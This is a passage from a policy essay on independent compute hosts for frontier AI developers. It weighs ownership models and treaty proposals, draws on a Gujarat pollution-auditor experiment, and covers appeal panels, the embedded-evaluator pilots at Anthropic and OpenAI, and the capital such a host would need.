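| Host run by several states | Member governments | Taxpayers, and perhaps users | A council of members, or a panel | One member blocks action, or members use the host against rivals |

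**A company barred from building models** would not compete with its customers. The chip maker TSMC similarly manufactures chips for companies that compete with each other and doesn't sell its own designs. Such a ban may not last, though. When the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s, a court settlement barred the new regional companies from making equipment and from several other businesses. The companies campaigned against these limits, and Congress replaced the limits in 1996. Changing the host's charter should therefore require an outsider's consent. The company would also need a cap on each customer's share of revenue, because the ban wouldn't reduce its dependence on rent.

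**A cooperative** suits developers that would each accept a limit if it also bound the others. SWIFT has this structure, but its owners have mostly let governments decide whom to exclude. Votes are hard to allocate. If members vote in proportion to their use, the largest developer has the most influence over its own case. If each member has one vote, three of five could suspend a competitor that was pulling ahead. A cooperative should probably let its members set the budget and have outsiders rule on breaches.

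**A trustee** would hold legal title to the chips and lease them out under a trust deed that lists the safety conditions. Similar vehicles already exist for lenders. One bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. A safety trustee could use the same legal form, but the deed would have to rank the safety conditions ahead of the lenders' interest in uninterrupted rent.

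The trust also has to be hard to overrule. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors to the company's board, but the blogger Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, says the founders and employees together can overrule it. He thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. A host's trustee could easily end up in the same position if the host's tenants or lenders could replace it.

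**A regulated utility** charges prices that cover its running costs, the wear on its equipment and an allowed return on the money invested in it. A host run this way, with $40 billion of assets and an allowed return of 8%, would earn $3.2 billion a year. Some US states let electricity companies recover their fixed costs even when customers use less, so they have no reason to oppose energy saving. A similar rule could let a host recover rent lost in a justified suspension. This would remove the main financial argument against enforcing, but the other customers would pay for it. Utilities also normally have a duty to serve everybody, so the law would need an exception for developers in breach. And a utility earns more by owning more equipment, which gives it a reason to build too many data centres.

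#### Which treaty proposals include a host?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) proposes that middle-sized economies, such as those in Europe, pool their compute, researchers and data to train their own leading models. They would use a few core sites and share costs, perhaps in proportion to each member's contribution, as at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The partnership would not be a state-run host, because it would not rent machines to outside developers or hold chips for them.

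*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions. Only one of them, an allied partnership, would hold compute.

| Proposal | Would it hold compute? | What could it stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled development (Abecassis and colleagues) | Yes, for members' own models | Its own training runs |
| National regulation (Belfield) | No | Runs that break the rules, by order |
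| International AI agency (Belfield) | No; it would monitor and inspect | Nothing directly |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | No | Chip sales to states outside the scheme |
| US-led allied partnership (Belfield) | Yes | Runs on its own clusters |

The partnership would bring together the US government, its allies and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and move the largest training runs to very secure sites. It would have custody, but it would also develop the models, so it wouldn't be a neutral host. Belfield rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because advanced AI has far more military and security uses than the research at CERN, but also because the risk of espionage would be very high. In his own judgement, the partnership ranks above private and national projects for legitimacy, safety and three other qualities, second for security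 and last for feasibility. One of his models is the F-35 fighter programme, which he notes is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The chip agreement could give states some control over chips without taking custody of them. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a signed certificate, and chips that start a large run only after several parties approve it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists jointly built data centres, which are closer to actual hosting by states that distrust each other, though their purpose is to check claims.

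### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

An independent host's decisions depend on evaluators' reports, whoever owns the host, and a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can influence the report. Economists have tested a remedy for a similar problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In a two-year field experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement for some of the plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

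They divided 473 plants into two groups at random. The 240 plants in the comparison group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
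- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For particles such as dust and soot, auditors in the comparison group reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the same auditor's work under both systems, so it didn't come from better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, the average cut would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd.

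Most of the changes happened at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Truthful reports also mattered partly because the regulator could punish plants, and even close them. A host would provide that enforcement for AI developers.

| Feature in Gujarat | Version for a compute host | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The host draws an evaluator by lot from an approved list | Only a handful of organisations can test a leading model |
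| Central pool | Every customer pays a levy with its rent | Developers may try to influence the pool's budget |
| Re-checks | A second evaluator repeats one evaluation in five | Two honest evaluators may disagree |
| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn more for finding planted faults | Real dangers may not resemble planted ones |

The levy could be small. Twenty evaluators at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year, or 0.2% of the revenue of a host that earned $5 billion. The pool would also keep evaluators from competing for developers' business by being lenient, as New York's garages did.

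Re-checking one report in five catches a single false report only 20% of the time. An evaluator that filed five false reports would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one re-checked. Deciding what counts as a false report is harder. The engineers in Gujarat could re-check a pollution reading by putting an instrument in the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous a model is. Planting hidden flaws in test models would help, because whoever trained them in knows what the evaluator should find.

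### Separating the judge from the host

Outside evaluators could find the facts, a panel could decide whether they amount to a breach, and the host could carry out the decision. The host would then need no opinion on AI safety, and its commercial interests would have less influence on the outcome. Even a host that trains a rival model could carry out a panel's order with some credibility, though it could still delay.

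Evaluators shouldn't decide cases, because they need the developer's cooperation for their next evaluation. Several bodies might instead appoint a nine-member panel, with each member serving a single six-year term. Members would own no shares in developers or hosts, and three chosen by lot would hear each case. If each judges correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of the three is right about 90% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, since all three would read the same evaluator's report.

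The panel could act as the adjudicator in the contract clause proposed earlier and decide within five working days. An appeal would go to three other members, who could consider new evidence and would have 20 working days to decide. A halt to training should remain in force during the appeal, because the developer keeps its saved work and can resume. The host should wait for the result before ending the contract, because a developer that has lost its machines to another tenant may not get them back.

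Most systems of this kind give the right of appeal to the party that faces the penalty. But if only the developer can appeal, no appeal will correct a decision that was too lenient. The evaluator should therefore also be able to challenge a decision not to act, as international sport allows. In January 2019, a tribunal of swimming's world federation cleared the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang of breaking anti-doping rules during a test. The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years in February 2020. Switzerland's highest court cancelled that ruling in December 2020 because the panel chairman's tweets cast doubt on his impartiality. A new panel reduced the ban to four years and three months in June 2021.

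The watchdog's appeal corrected a lenient decision and the court corrected a flawed panel, but the process took nearly two and a half years, longer than a leading AI model usually stays in the lead. An appeals panel for a compute host would need strict deadlines, and someone would have to check its members' public statements before they hear a case.

### Progress with embedded evaluators

AI companies have begun to set up the fact-finding part. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators who don't belong to AI companies, do no other significant business with them and take no payment that depends on what they find.

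As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That would be more control than the companies' pledges implied. Anthropic said the sources' account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports.

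Ten days later, Anthropic announced the access for six METR employees, which is similar to that of its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier do not. METR, alone in the top tier, also has employee-like access. Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information from METR's reports, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

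OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, and its terms are tighter:

- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.
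- METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) and is due to test its monitoring.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, so this is closer to consulting than to auditing.

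Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

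Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. Evaluators' contracts should protect employees who answer their questions, since a right to interview employees is of little use if they expect to lose their jobs for talking.

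The White House accord covers more companies, but less of its work has started. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells such audits, but the question is fair, and the re-checks in Gujarat are one answer.

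| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor? | A random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Payment from a common pool? | Yes | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Independent re-checks? | Yes | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Who could act on a bad report? | The state regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |

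Anthropic compares its programme to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can restrict the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A contract that made compute depend on a certificate would give the findings that weight, but it would also give developers a much stronger reason to influence the evaluator. The host should therefore bring in random assignment and pooled payment before it relies on certificates.

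### Objections to an independent host

A host that serves most leading developers would have great power over speech and research. It might first suspend dangerous training runs and later object to a model's political answers, or refuse a researcher whose work embarrassed a board member. Its charter could limit suspensions to a short list of grounds, forbid conditions on what models say, exempt small training runs (which covers nearly all university research), and require every ruling to be public. These limits would help, but the board could still interpret "safety" too broadly or amend the charter. Competition between hosts would protect developers more, since a developer that lost an unfair case could rent elsewhere, but it would also let developers avoid fair rulings. Because no safeguard fully prevents a host from abusing its power to enforce conditions, there is a case for several hosts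 under one panel's rules instead of a single host.

A government could also take control of the host or pressure it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a government may press a company that limits the government's use of AI, and a host serving five developers would let officials pressure all five at once. Governments already have legal power over the hyperscalers, so the host would add only part of this risk. Having owners and panel members from several countries would make it harder to pressure the host quietly, as would requiring it to publish government orders where the law allows. These measures would not stop a state from seizing machines on its own territory in an emergency.

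Hosting several developers together creates a single target. Suppose five developers use separate hosts, each with a 2% chance of a serious break-in every year. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and the thieves usually get one company's models. If all five share one host with the same 2% chance, break-ins are rarer, but each could expose all five companies' models. An average of 0.1 companies a year lose their models in either case, but the worst case is much worse with a shared host. A shared host is therefore safer only if its security is clearly better. Separate sites, and keys that the host doesn't hold, would keep one break-in from reaching every customer.

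Sudden loss of service could hurt people who had nothing to do with a breach, such as patients whose hospital uses the model to sort test results. The proposed clause already protects models in public use and limits an emergency withdrawal to 72 hours. A host could also require each developer to keep its previous, already evaluated model ready to take over. Users would then get slightly worse answers for a few days, which most could tolerate. The host's finances also matter, because its bankruptcy might interrupt more services than enforcement would.

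### How much capital would a host need?

A useful host has to be large enough for a leading training run. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for the largest cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028, if the cost keeps growing 1.9-fold a year. They advise caution with these figures, and in their notes they cite forecasts of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

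The calculation below uses Hargreaves Lansdown's estimate of $30–50 billion per gigawatt for a complete site. It assumes that the host borrows half the cost at 7%, roughly what CoreWeave pays, and repays the loan over five years. It also assumes that each gigawatt costs $1 billion a year to run. The reserve covers nine months without rent, the same idle period as in the earlier weak-market example.

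| Size of host | Cost to build | Reserve | Money needed besides loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 gigawatts, about the size of Colossus 1 | $9–15 billion | $1.1–1.7 billion | $6–9 billion |
| 1 gigawatt | $30–50 billion | $3.8–5.8 billion | $19–31 billion |
| 2 gigawatts | $60–100 billion | $7.6–11.6 billion | $38–62 billion |

The smallest host could hold one leading training run in 2026 but probably not in 2028. It would also depend on the developer using it. If no customer may take more than 15% of the capacity, a host needs 2 gigawatts to offer any customer a cluster the size of Colossus 1, which is 0.3 gigawatts (0.3 ÷ 0.15 = 2).

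Philanthropy alone is unlikely to pay for an independent host. The $500 million that started Voltage Park is less than a tenth of what the smallest host would need. Governments could afford it. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments to AI computing sites at more than €20 billion, though the EU made them for other purposes. Developers could afford it too, since Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public. But a developer that prepays for a building will expect influence over the host, and chip makers and banks will want the machines to keep earning money. The host would have to limit each funder's votes as strictly as it limits each customer's share of revenue.

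Judging breaches of safety conditions costs far less than owning chips. Twenty evaluators and a panel with its own staff might cost $20 million a year, less than 0.2% of CoreWeave's annualized third-quarter revenue. Founders who couldn't raise $6 billion could start with the panel and offer its rulings to existing hosts. Those hosts would have to write the panel into their contracts, and a host that depended on one developer for a third of its revenue might refuse.
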